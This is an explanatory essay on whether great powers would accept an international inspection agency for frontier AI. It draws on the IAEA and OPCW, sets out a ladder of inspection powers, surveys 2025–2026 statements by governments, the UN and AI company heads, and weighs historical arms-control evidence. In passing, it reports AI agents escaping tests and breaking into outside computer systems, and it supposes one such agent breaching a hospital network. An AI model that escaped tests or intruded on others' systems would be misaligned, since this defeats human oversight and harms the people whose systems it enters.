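# Would great powers accept a global inspection agency for advanced AI?

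## What an AI inspection agency would do and what states would give up

States would create an international inspection agency for AI by treaty, and its staff could check how companies and governments develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. No such agency exists. Most proposals model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons. An AI agency would need the consent of the great powers, above all the United States and China, which lead in frontier AI.

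Supporters of an inspection agency fear that advanced AI could help people build biological or nuclear weapons, or that developers could lose control of a system that acts against human interests. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists both among policymakers' concerns, along with sharper rivalry between major powers and a greater risk of war. Rivalry also makes the other dangers harder to manage, because a government that wants its companies to slow down and test a risky system has little reason to ask them to if it suspects that a rival is pressing ahead. Inspectors could ease that suspicion through verification, which means giving one party evidence that another is keeping an agreement.

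### Where the idea came from

The phrase "IAEA for AI" dates from the spring of 2023. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had already called for such an agency at a US Senate hearing, as The Decoder noted. On 22 May three of its leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, gave more detail in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wanted an international authority over any project above a certain threshold of capability or of compute, the processing power used to train or run AI. The authority could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how widely they deployed a model. Projects below the threshold would be exempt, and individual countries would still decide matters such as what an AI may say. The three thought tracking compute and energy use might make the plan workable, and suggested that companies voluntarily adopt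 parts of it first, followed by individual countries.

Reuters' *UN chief backs idea of global AI watchdog like nuclear agency* (2023) reports that on 12 June UN Secretary-General António Guterres backed the idea of an AI agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). His remarks in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders* were more careful than the headlines. He liked the IAEA because it rests on solid technical knowledge and has some regulatory functions, "even if limited". He added that only member states could create an AI equivalent.

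Within weeks, Afina and Lewis (2023) objected in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that nuclear weapons require special materials, such as plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which inspectors can detect in tiny traces, while AI is mostly software, which people can copy and which has uses everywhere. They preferred a body like the UN's climate science panel. Their objection is strong against any plan to control finished models but weaker against a plan to monitor the training of new ones. They grant that training can take heavy investment and supercomputers, and inspectors can visit the buildings that house supercomputers.

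### How existing inspectors work

An inspection body starts with what a state tells it. Under the IAEA's safeguards system, a nuclear facility lists the type, quantity, form and location of all the material it holds, and any changes since its last report. Inspectors then visit and take their own measurements. Analysts compare the facility's report and the inspectors' measurements with other information, including news reports, scientific papers and tips from other states. According to *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026), the system works because of this comparison, which leads to a conclusion about each state roughly once a year.

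Those conclusions vary in strength. In 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 sites. It concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of those states. Another 61 had granted it the same wider access, but it could vouch only for the material they had declared because it was still assessing whether they had hidden anything. This difference matters for AI too, because counting the chips in a declared data centre is much easier than showing that no secret data centre exists.

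The IAEA reports its findings to governments through its Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries and meets quarterly (Al-Monitor, 2026). In grave cases, the Director General also reports to the UN Security Council, as the IAEA (2026) did on Iran.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, does similar work for the treaty that bans chemical arms. It has 193 member states and about 500 staff, the latter figure according to UNEG, a network of UN evaluation offices. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, puts the number of inspectors at about 100. An annual conference of all members oversees the organisation, and a 41-member Executive Council runs it between conferences. The OPCW carried out 200 industrial inspections in 39 countries in 2025, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General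 to the Executive Council* (2026). In 2024 it carried out 229 inspections, of which 200 were industrial and took an average of about 11 inspector-days each (OPCW, 2025). These are few inspections for a worldwide industry. An AI agency might need fewer, because far fewer sites can train a frontier model, but each would probably take longer.

### A ladder of powers

"Inspection agency" can describe bodies with very different powers. The table arranges those powers from the least intrusive to the most.

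| Rung | What the agency may do | What the state gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Publish science | Almost nothing, though it may dislike the findings |
| 2 | Receive reports | Secrecy about its large sites and what they hold |
| 3 | Monitor sites remotely | Control over when outsiders learn of a change |
| 4 | Make routine visits to declared sites | The right to keep foreign officials out of those sites |
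| 5 | Make challenge inspections anywhere, at short notice | The choice of which sites to open |
| 6 | Order a halt | The final decision about its own AI projects |
| 7 | Own the technology | Independent possession of frontier AI |

Suppose a company starts training a model on tens of thousands of specialised chips in a data centre and expects the run to last several months. Its government hopes to use the model for defence as well as for business.

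An agency that only publishes science would have to rely on public information. The UN already has a body of this kind, the 40-member panel that Guterres presented to reporters in the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Krawec suggests a public database of company announcements, research papers, patent filings and chip shipments, modelled on one that the IAEA uses internally. Nobody would need a government's permission to build it. It would probably show that a data centre existed and roughly how big it was, but not what a company was training there.

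With a duty to report, the company would have to file an inventory of its chips, processors, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec expects that the agency would keep these lists confidential, as the IAEA does with state declarations, but considers mandatory reporting hard to achieve soon because it needs a central body with the power to demand the lists. Governments would have to report too, as they do under the chemical weapons treaty, which requires them to collect data from their own industry and laboratories and file it by fixed dates each year. According to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*, they must declare past activity within 90 days after the year ends, and planned activity at least 60 or 90 days before the year begins, depending on the chemical. An AI treaty might require a government to give notice of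 a large training run before it started, which would mean telling an outside agency about a project that rivals might not have noticed.

Remote monitoring would remove the delay. If the company added 20,000 chips in March, power meters and cameras would show the change that month, without the agency having to wait for the next declaration. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would rely mainly on remote monitoring to verify an AI treaty, using data on power grids, chip exports and patterns of cloud use, with visits as a backstop. They studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms-control treaties and found that international inspectorates used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states that inspected each other directly. A later section discusses whether instruments can technically do this for AI without leaking secrets.

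On routine visits, inspectors could count chips against the inventory, read training records and question engineers. They would also face a dual-use problem that chemical inspectors mostly avoid. Sarin, as Andersson Sundén and colleagues remark, has no civilian use, whereas the same cluster of chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The inspectors would therefore have to judge how dangerous a capability is, and people who can do that are expensive. Senior engineers at the frontier earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, while IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000. The state would be admitting foreigners who understood what they saw and could take that knowledge home.

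A data centre might pass every visit while a rival government suspects that the real training run is on a military base 300 kilometres away. In such cases, a challenge inspection lets one party to a treaty demand a short-notice look at any suspected site of another. These inspections are needed because states do file false or incomplete declarations. Of the 26 problems that the OPCW has raised with Syria's declaration since 2014, only seven had been resolved by March 2026. Yet no OPCW member requested a challenge inspection in 2024. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that governments have tended not to use the right when a great power backs the suspect. They propose that anomalies in compute data should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

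An agency with the power to halt training might test a company's half-finished model, find that it gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, and order the company to stop, even if the company's own government judged the risk acceptable. The IAEA and the OPCW have no comparable power to close a reactor or a chemical plant. OpenAI's proposal included part of this power, since its authority could restrict deployment. A state could therefore accept an AI agency with only the IAEA's powers and still refuse the one OpenAI described.

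Under the most far-reaching arrangement, an international body would take over the company's project. It would own the data centre, or at least the model, and employ the engineers. OpenAI made a related suggestion, that major governments could set up a joint project and fold many current efforts into it. The state would lose any lead over its rivals and the option of building frontier systems for its own armed forces.

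### Two senses of ceding sovereignty

A state cedes sovereignty, in the broad sense, when it lets an outside body enter its territory, demand information or give binding orders on matters the state would otherwise decide alone. Governments treat granting access and information very differently from accepting binding orders.

A state that consents to inspection is exercising its sovereignty, because it negotiates and signs the terms and can later withdraw its consent. Iran applied the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 until February 2021 (IAEA, 2025). North Korea expelled inspectors and left the agency in 1994, a case that Quartz raised when OpenAI published its proposal.

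In practice, a state can withdraw its consent to inspection if it is willing to accept the consequences, even when the law forbids it. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran stopped sending the IAEA accounting reports on its facilities. The IAEA told Iran in 2026 that it could not suspend its basic safeguards agreement "under any circumstances", but the agency had no means of its own to make Iran comply. The EU noted that inspectors could reach no conclusion for 2025 about the material at several of the facilities.

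The other act is to transfer a decision, so that an outside body can bind the state against its will. On the ladder, this begins with the power to order a halt. Existing agencies mostly leave decisions with governments. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (2025) says that its staff cannot open an investigation by themselves, and the Director-General repeated this in March 2026 about alleged chemical attacks in Sudan. Challenge inspections come close to transferring a decision, because a state agrees to them once, in the treaty, and has much less say over each one. Automatic triggers would bring them closer, because a formula would start inspections that now require a government's request.

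Much of the disagreement over whether great powers would accept an AI agency comes from failing to distinguish letting inspectors in from taking orders. Great powers have let inspectors in even though they dislike taking orders, so their attitude to one does not show whether they would accept the other.

### Whose consent matters most

The chemical weapons treaty is a better guide than the IAEA to how an AI agency would treat the strongest states, because it binds strong and weak members to the same rules. In late 2025 and early 2026, OPCW inspectors worked in the United States, Russia and China. The IAEA applies its full safeguards to countries without nuclear weapons, but in the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France it checks only selected facilities, under agreements that those governments offered voluntarily. An AI agency modeled on the IAEA would be more lenient with the two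 countries that lead in frontier AI than with countries that have none.

The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2024 that only a handful of countries develop advanced AI systems and chips. If either the United States or China stayed out, the agency would miss a large share of the activity it was meant to monitor, and the other country would have a good reason to leave. China would gain little by opening its data centres to inspectors who could not enter American ones, and the same is true in reverse.

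Taiwan manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines from the Netherlands and Japan, and South Korea makes much of the memory. These countries' export records could give an agency an independent check on what states declare. If a country had bought 500,000 chips and declared 300,000, inspectors could ask about the other 200,000. Suppliers could also refuse to sell to states that stayed outside the agreement. That pressure has limits, because suppliers cannot recall chips already installed, and China makes AI chips of its own. Supplier countries also cannot give inspectors access to data centres in the United States or China.

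## What governments and AI companies have said and agreed

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to let foreign inspectors check its frontier AI. The US government rejects global governance of AI outright. China wants the UN to take the lead but has not offered access to its own sites. The two governments have agreed to hold talks with each other, to set up a channel for AI incidents and to keep humans in charge of major military decisions. Twenty mostly small and middle-sized countries made the clearest request for an international body with any verification powers, and the head of one American AI company asked for something similar.

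Most of these positions date from the autumn of 2026, after a summer in which AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' computer systems. At the UN General Assembly that September, speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Five delegations had raised it four years earlier.

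The table shows where the main commitments and proposals fall on the ladder of powers from the previous section. Rung 1 is publishing science, rung 2 is receiving reports, rung 3 is remote monitoring and rung 4 is routine visits.

| Commitment or proposal | Standing in December 2026 | Highest rung |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel on AI | At work | 1 |
| UN draft resolution introduced by Russia | Approved in committee | 1 |
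| US–China channel for AI incidents | Agreed in September | 2 in part, since each side would inform the other and no agency takes part |
| US–China statement on military AI | Agreed in November | None |
| Incident reports and common standards, requested by OpenAI's chief executive | Proposed | 2 |
| Verification systems, requested by Anthropic's chief executive | Proposed | 3 or 4, depending on the design |
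| Institution requested by Finland, Norway and 18 other countries | Proposed | 3 or 4, depending on the design |
| UN Secretary-General's framework with independent oversight | Proposed for late 2027 | Not yet clear |

Washington and Beijing have agreed to nothing above the second rung.

### The United States

President Donald Trump set out the American position in his speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September. He rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI and said that the United States would encourage the technology rather than rein it in, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He did not want to stifle a technology he expected to be bigger than the industrial revolution. Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026) reports him saying that the United States will watch AI closely through its own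 Department of Justice.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took the same position at the UN Security Council the next day. He said worries about control were no reason to pause the development of AI "or to constrain it with new global governance structure" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Instead, he offered allies and partners a share in the benefits. He did not object to governments discussing AI at the UN, but he warned that such talks "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", a remark the Center on International Cooperation highlighted.

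Taken literally, the two men's statements rule out any new UN agency, even one whose inspectors could only look and report. Neither man objected to an arrangement between the United States and one other country, and within days the administration made a limited one with China. If the United States ever agreed to inspection, a two-country treaty like those of the Cold War would contradict fewer of these statements than a global agency would.

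*What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces how the United States became less supportive of international work on AI. In 2019, during Trump's first term, the United States endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, and welcomed similar ones from the G20. In 2020 it helped found the Global Partnership on AI. Under President Biden, it backed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, then a UN General Assembly resolution on AI and the Council of Europe's AI treaty in 2024. In early 2025, the second Trump administration declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.

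The break became explicit that September, when Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies "to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes the speech. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* points out that the United States had taken a different tone when it hosted a Council debate on AI less than a year earlier.

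A later president could therefore return to international cooperation fairly easily, but none of the measures that earlier administrations backed gave foreign inspectors the right to enter an American data centre.

### China

Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, spoke at the same Council meeting as Kratsios. He called on countries to align their AI strategies, rules and technical standards and soon reach broad consensus on a global framework, mainly through the UN, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He also asked governments to keep improving regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation against AI risks, and to ensure humans always make the final decision when armed forces use AI. In Xinhua's summary, he doesn't mention inspection or verification.

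Emergency response across borders would require governments to send each other some reports, so Fu's proposal reaches the second rung at most. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework, which separates it from the United States. But UN oversight could mean an annual meeting or inspections of Chinese data centres, and a government can support annual meetings for years without getting any closer to accepting inspections.

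Fu spoke to the Council again on 24 November, in a debate on technology and conflict. According to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), he objected to states using a lead in technology to infringe the sovereignty of others or meddle in their domestic politics. He also warned against stretching the idea of national security too far and putting up technological barriers, presumably referring to American export controls. A Chinese diplomat could make the same argument against intrusive inspectors. In Xinhua's accounts of the two speeches, Fu neither accepts foreign inspection nor rules it out.

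China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for a system of risk testing and for countries to share information about AI threats. It does not propose that anyone check what a country shares.

At the same time, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Fu told the Council in September that it had been established in Shanghai as the first intergovernmental organisation for AI, and invited more countries to join. Representatives of Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed its founding agreement on 31 July 2026, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). None of the five is a leading developer of frontier AI. Fu presented the organisation as an open platform for cooperation, which is different from an inspectorate. It could still affect the prospects for an inspectorate, because China now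 has its own institution to promote and may prefer to add functions to it rather than help build a rival body elsewhere.

Chinese officials have held to this general position more consistently than American officials have held to theirs, as CSIS also found. In September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the Security Council that the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting*, 2025). The next day he called the UN's new scientific panel and its Global Dialogue on AI "a significant step forward" (Ma, *Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025). Chinese officials have sounded more resigned about military AI. In a June 2026 speech, China's disarmament ambassador, Shen Jian, called its spread through the world's armed forces irreversible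 and stressed the need to prevent risks, according to a summary by Fudan University (2026).

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in the same week as the UN debates. Afterwards the White House announced a US–China dialogue on the "risks and benefits" of AI, with the next meeting due by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some observers compared the channel to the Cold War's red telephone. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* that China's Foreign Ministry confirmed both steps in a one-page statement with few details. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

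These promises require very little of the two governments. Berkowitz observed that the White House did not explain which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Borenstein and Peltz reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had spoken before the summit of a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. A duty to notify would have been stronger than a channel that either side may use when it chooses.

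If an AI agent escaped from a test in Hangzhou and got into the computers of a hospital network in Ohio, Beijing could use the channel to warn Washington and explain that nobody had ordered an attack. That might prevent a dangerous overreaction. But the Americans would have to rely on Beijing's account of what had happened, with no right to see the developer's records or visit the site. The agreement contains no announced means of verification. The announced subject of the dialogue, risks and benefits, is broad enough to include verification but does not commit either side to discussing it.

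The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua was still using "artificial intelligence" two months later.

In November the two leaders met again, in Shenzhen, and agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side explained how this would work, and Washington was tightening its restrictions on Chinese companies at the same time. The promise does not fit on the ladder because it gives no outsider any power. Inspectors can count missiles, but this promise would be unusually hard to check, because whether an officer decides on a strike or merely approves what the software recommends depends on training, time pressure and code that engineers can change overnight.

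These agreements are more than symbolic. The September summit "produced no major breakthroughs", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but analysts valued the working groups it created. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contact suggested an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". The AI safety channel is also useful groundwork for an inspection agency. To operate it, officials on both sides will have to work out what counts as an AI incident, and any treaty with inspectors would first need shared definitions of that kind.

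### The call for an institution

The leaders of Norway and Finland made the most direct request for international verification. On 21 September, the day before Trump's speech, they and 19 other signatories published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of Finland, 2026). They wanted companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN member states to "explore creating" an international body "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

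The wording is cautious throughout. To "explore" means to study, and to "enable" verification could mean either employing inspectors or writing test methods for national laboratories to apply to their own companies. When a developer crossed a capability threshold, the body would call a meeting of governments, which could decide to do nothing. The Nordic proposal gives the body no power to issue orders, so states would be asked for access and information at most.

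Besides the Norwegian prime minister and Finland's president and prime minister, leaders or foreign ministers signed for Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Denmark, Estonia, Germany, Iceland, Ireland, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Latvia, Moldova, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Ursula von der Leyen signed as President of the European Commission. The list spans several continents and includes some close American allies, but none of the five permanent members of the Security Council. Among the countries important to the supply of chips, the Netherlands signed but Japan, South Korea and Taiwan did not. Leaders of other countries can still sign the appeal.

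Britain and France were not on the list, although their ministers had spoken in favour of international rules. At the Council meeting, British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband agreed with AI companies that governments could not rely on the companies to prevent a disaster. Borenstein and Peltz reported that Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to seek a single set of global standards. Inspectors could use such standards to judge compliance, but the G20 has no inspectors and Miliband did not propose any.

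France did more than any other permanent member to put the subject before the Council. France, Denmark and Greece supported a joint statement on AI and international security that Slovenia initiated on 31 December 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. In September 2026, as Council president, France convened the Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age and said the international community must now regulate AI.

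President Emmanuel Macron told the General Assembly that he wanted every region to have its own computing power and be able to audit the models it uses, and that France meant to take part in the race for frontier AI, as Xinhua reported. Auditing imported models helps a country protect itself, but it doesn't commit that country to letting others audit its own models.

### The United Nations and the November vote

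In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, according to PBS News' *Day 3 of the 2025 United Nations General Assembly* (2025). The panel publishes science and the Dialogue is a forum for governments to talk, so neither goes beyond the first rung.

The panel's co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has called for measures beyond the panel's powers. He told the Security Council in September that governments needed a common definition of AI incidents, a shared way to report them, and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for the licensing of frontier AI. An international agency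 with the power to refuse licences would belong near the top of the ladder, but governments could instead issue licences themselves.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea of an "IAEA for AI" in 2023. He now calls for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, and on 23 November 2026, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, he urged member states to develop it within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he argued countries needed credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) adds that he considered international oversight necessary for humanity to keep control of the technology.

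Guterres cannot enforce this deadline, and his term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue it. The summit's participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. But the text they issued, the Bridgetown Call to Action, is an appeal for investment in AI capacity in the Global South, and they also proposed shared regional pools of chips. Barbadian Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. For many governments, access to AI is at least as pressing as oversight of it, and they would probably be reluctant to vote for an agency that offered them only oversight.

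Russia's deputy UN ambassador told the Security Council in September that humans must keep control of AI, but that each state should decide on its own controls. According to Xinhua's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), he accepted international dialogue if it was inclusive, based on consensus and strictly between governments. The Stimson Center noted that a year earlier Russia had argued that Council work on AI would duplicate work elsewhere in the UN. National control rules out an agency that gives orders, and a consensus rule would let any government block inspections. Russia has less frontier AI to inspect than the United States or China. Its Security Council veto matters more than its AI, because an agency modeled on the IAEA would refer its most serious cases to the Council.

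In November Russia introduced a draft resolution on AI governance in the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reported that the committee approved it on 25 November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. The draft presents the UN as a forum for governments to discuss how civilian AI might serve development, and also covers support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

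Hostility to international oversight was not prominent among the reasons opponents gave. The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Britain pointed to the lack of consensus, which was awkward for Russia given what its diplomat had said in September. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Japan, Norway, Paraguay and Switzerland also voted against the draft.

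Supporters and abstainers also had reservations. Mexico voted in favour but wanted states to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate meaningfully in the next Dialogue.

The vote does not measure support for an AI agency. Norway voted no only two months after asking for an institution that could enable verification. But the 183 delegations split badly over a text that does not require anyone to open a building to inspectors, so a treaty with inspectors is unlikely to begin in a committee of all UN members. A smaller group of states would have a better chance of drafting one.

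### What the companies asked for

Three company heads also addressed the Security Council on 23 September: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts openly available models. Amodei and Altman asked governments to set safeguards. They disagreed with their own government in doing so, since Kratsios told the same meeting that no new global structure was needed.

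Altman said that companies should not build systems unless they could provide strong evidence that they could align them, monitor them and keep them safe. He asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast and accurate reporting of incidents, and secure channels through which governments and technical experts could share newly found vulnerabilities. These requests belong to the second rung. Xinhua's fairly full account of the speech does not mention the international authority he had proposed in 2023. He still wanted governments to make the final decisions, and Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) quotes him as saying that the most important ones "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He left open who would judge whether a company's evidence was strong enough, which an inspection agency could do.

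Amodei went further and proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, beginning with a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Stanciuc 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*). He also wanted common tests for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of incidents that matter to global security. The request most relevant to an inspection agency was for systems that would let states evaluate frontier models and verify that others were keeping their commitments. Such systems need some access, whether through instruments at a data centre or evaluators who can test the model. Amodei did not say whether an international agency should run them, and two rival governments could build the same systems between themselves.

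Amodei promised that Anthropic would slow its releases as much as necessary to make sure each one was safe, and Altman said the industry could not use the size of AI's benefits as an excuse for refusing to slow down, according to Central News Agency's *Anthropic執行長：為確保AI安全 必要時將放慢腳步* (2026). These are weak commitments to the Council, because each company would decide for itself when slowing was necessary. "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can," Bengio said, according to Stanciuc's report.

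Delangue worried less about powerful AI than about its concentration in a few companies and countries. He suggested requiring companies to share full records of what their agents do, which would give outsiders more detail than most incident reports do. He also wanted wider use of open-source models, and Fu encouraged open source too. An agency would find open-source models difficult to oversee. Inspectors could watch a company train one, but after its release anyone could copy and alter it without being observed.

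The companies' support is useful to an inspection agency because their staff would have to let inspectors in, explain records and answer questions. The agency would still need the consent of the companies' government, which could forbid them to show a foreign official anything. The support is also one-sided, since none of the four invited speakers the Council heard from, the three executives and Bengio, headed a Chinese AI company.

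## The view that great powers will refuse

Trump has called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasts this position even with Xi Jinping's. A later president could reverse it, but people who expect refusal think that would make little difference. In their view, any government in Washington or Beijing would consider a lead in AI too valuable to limit and would have too many secrets in its laboratories to open them to foreigners. Some Americans would also object on principle to an agency that voters do not control, and a president who wanted one would need the Senate to approve the treaty.

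### What a lead in AI could be worth

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, compare technologies by how deeply they change a field and how many fields they reach. Nuclear weapons transformed war but changed little else. Early information technology reached much of the economy but raised productivity only mildly. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect frontier AI to change many fields deeply, so a state that gave up a lead would lose both military and economic strength.

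The lead might also last. When Emery-Xu and colleagues wrote, the computing power for a frontier system cost around $100 million, while using a finished model could cost a few cents at a time. Those costs favour whoever already has the most customers, because they can spend the income on the next model. Emery-Xu and colleagues accept that rivals at the time could match an achievement within months. But if AI begins to make discoveries that build on one another, they think the gap could grow until nobody can close it.

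Governments mostly keep agreements with rivals because they expect retaliation if they break them. A lead of that kind would undermine this deterrent, because a single successful breach of an agreement on advanced AI might make the cheater too strong to retaliate against. A government that believed this could not try inspection and withdraw if it went badly, because by then it might already have lost.

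States that do not know who will win a race have some reason to limit it, since any of them might lose. A state that expects to win has much less reason, and leaders tend to overrate their position. President Harry Truman insisted that the Soviet Union would "never" build an atomic bomb, although the physicist Robert Oppenheimer told him it soon would. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that limits would be easiest to agree on before any country pulls far ahead, and that if the United States or China had a large lead, it would be hard to find anything to offer that country in exchange for accepting them.

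They also describe how limits could make the world less safe. If one state were far ahead, the others might stop racing because they could not catch up, and the leader could take more care. A cap on AI development would hold the leader back while the others caught up. Several states might then be close to a breakthrough at the same time, each tempted to cheat or skip safety tests. An American official who believed this could refuse a treaty for the sake of safety as well as power.

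*The AI power paradox* argues that states need not choose between using AI to expand national power and stifling it to avoid its risks. That is a fair criticism of the cruder arguments for refusal, since inspectors could check safety measures without capping what a model can do. It is less convincing when the safety measures take months, because a state that spent those months testing could still fall behind one that did not.

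### The record on weapons without a substitute

Emery-Xu and colleagues list about 40 arms-control agreements since 1868 and find no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Smaller states have given up such weapons, but they could often rely on a great power for protection, and great powers have no comparable protector.

Three treaties seem to contradict this view, and its proponents answer each one. The great powers signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development of a whole class of weapons. They reply that germs can infect the side that releases them and that nuclear weapons were a better deterrent. British analysts judged at the time that biological weapons had a "negligible additional deterrent effect" beside the hydrogen bomb. The signatories thought verification was impossible, but they signed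 without it because a violation would not have critically threatened them. The Soviet Union then flagrantly violated the treaty.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but leaves states free to develop them, and the superpowers had largely lost interest in space weapons by the time they signed it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences that did not yet work well enough to change the strategic balance, and the United States withdrew once they began to look workable.

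Other agreements are harder tests of the claim. The chemical weapons treaty binds the great powers, and Emery-Xu and colleagues list its verification as intrusive. The treaty still fits their claim if explosives and nuclear weapons count as substitutes for poison gas, which is reasonable for a great power's army. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and they let each other's inspectors watch. Both could still reach the same targets with submarines, aircraft and longer-range missiles, so this case fits the claim too.

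The START treaties fit this view less well, because they limited long-range nuclear arms, the most powerful weapons either side had. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that once each country could absorb a first strike and still destroy the other, one more warhead was worth little, which accounts for the limits. But they list satellites and other remote means as the only verification for START I and New START, when both treaties also provided for on-site inspections. They therefore understate how much access great powers have granted each other.

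The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is probably the best counterexample to the view that great powers will refuse to limit their most important weapons. Five naval powers capped their battleships, then the main measure of strength at sea, before aircraft carriers were ready to replace them. The treaty had no inspectors, although battleships are hard to hide. Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave.

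A narrower claim fits these cases better. Great powers have accepted ceilings on the number of decisive weapons, particularly when more weapons would have added little or when rivals could count them from a distance. They have not agreed to stop improving a decisive technology that had no substitute. Nobody yet knows whether AI resembles warheads in this respect. That depends on whether each advance will keep adding to a state's power or whether, beyond some point, more capable systems will add little.

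Hindsight also weakens the claim, because once a state has given up a weapon, historians can usually find a reason why it did not need it. The British assessment of biological weapons is stronger evidence than most because the analysts made it at the time. The claim is also only about restrictions, so a treaty that let inspectors visit data centres without capping anything would not be an exception to it.

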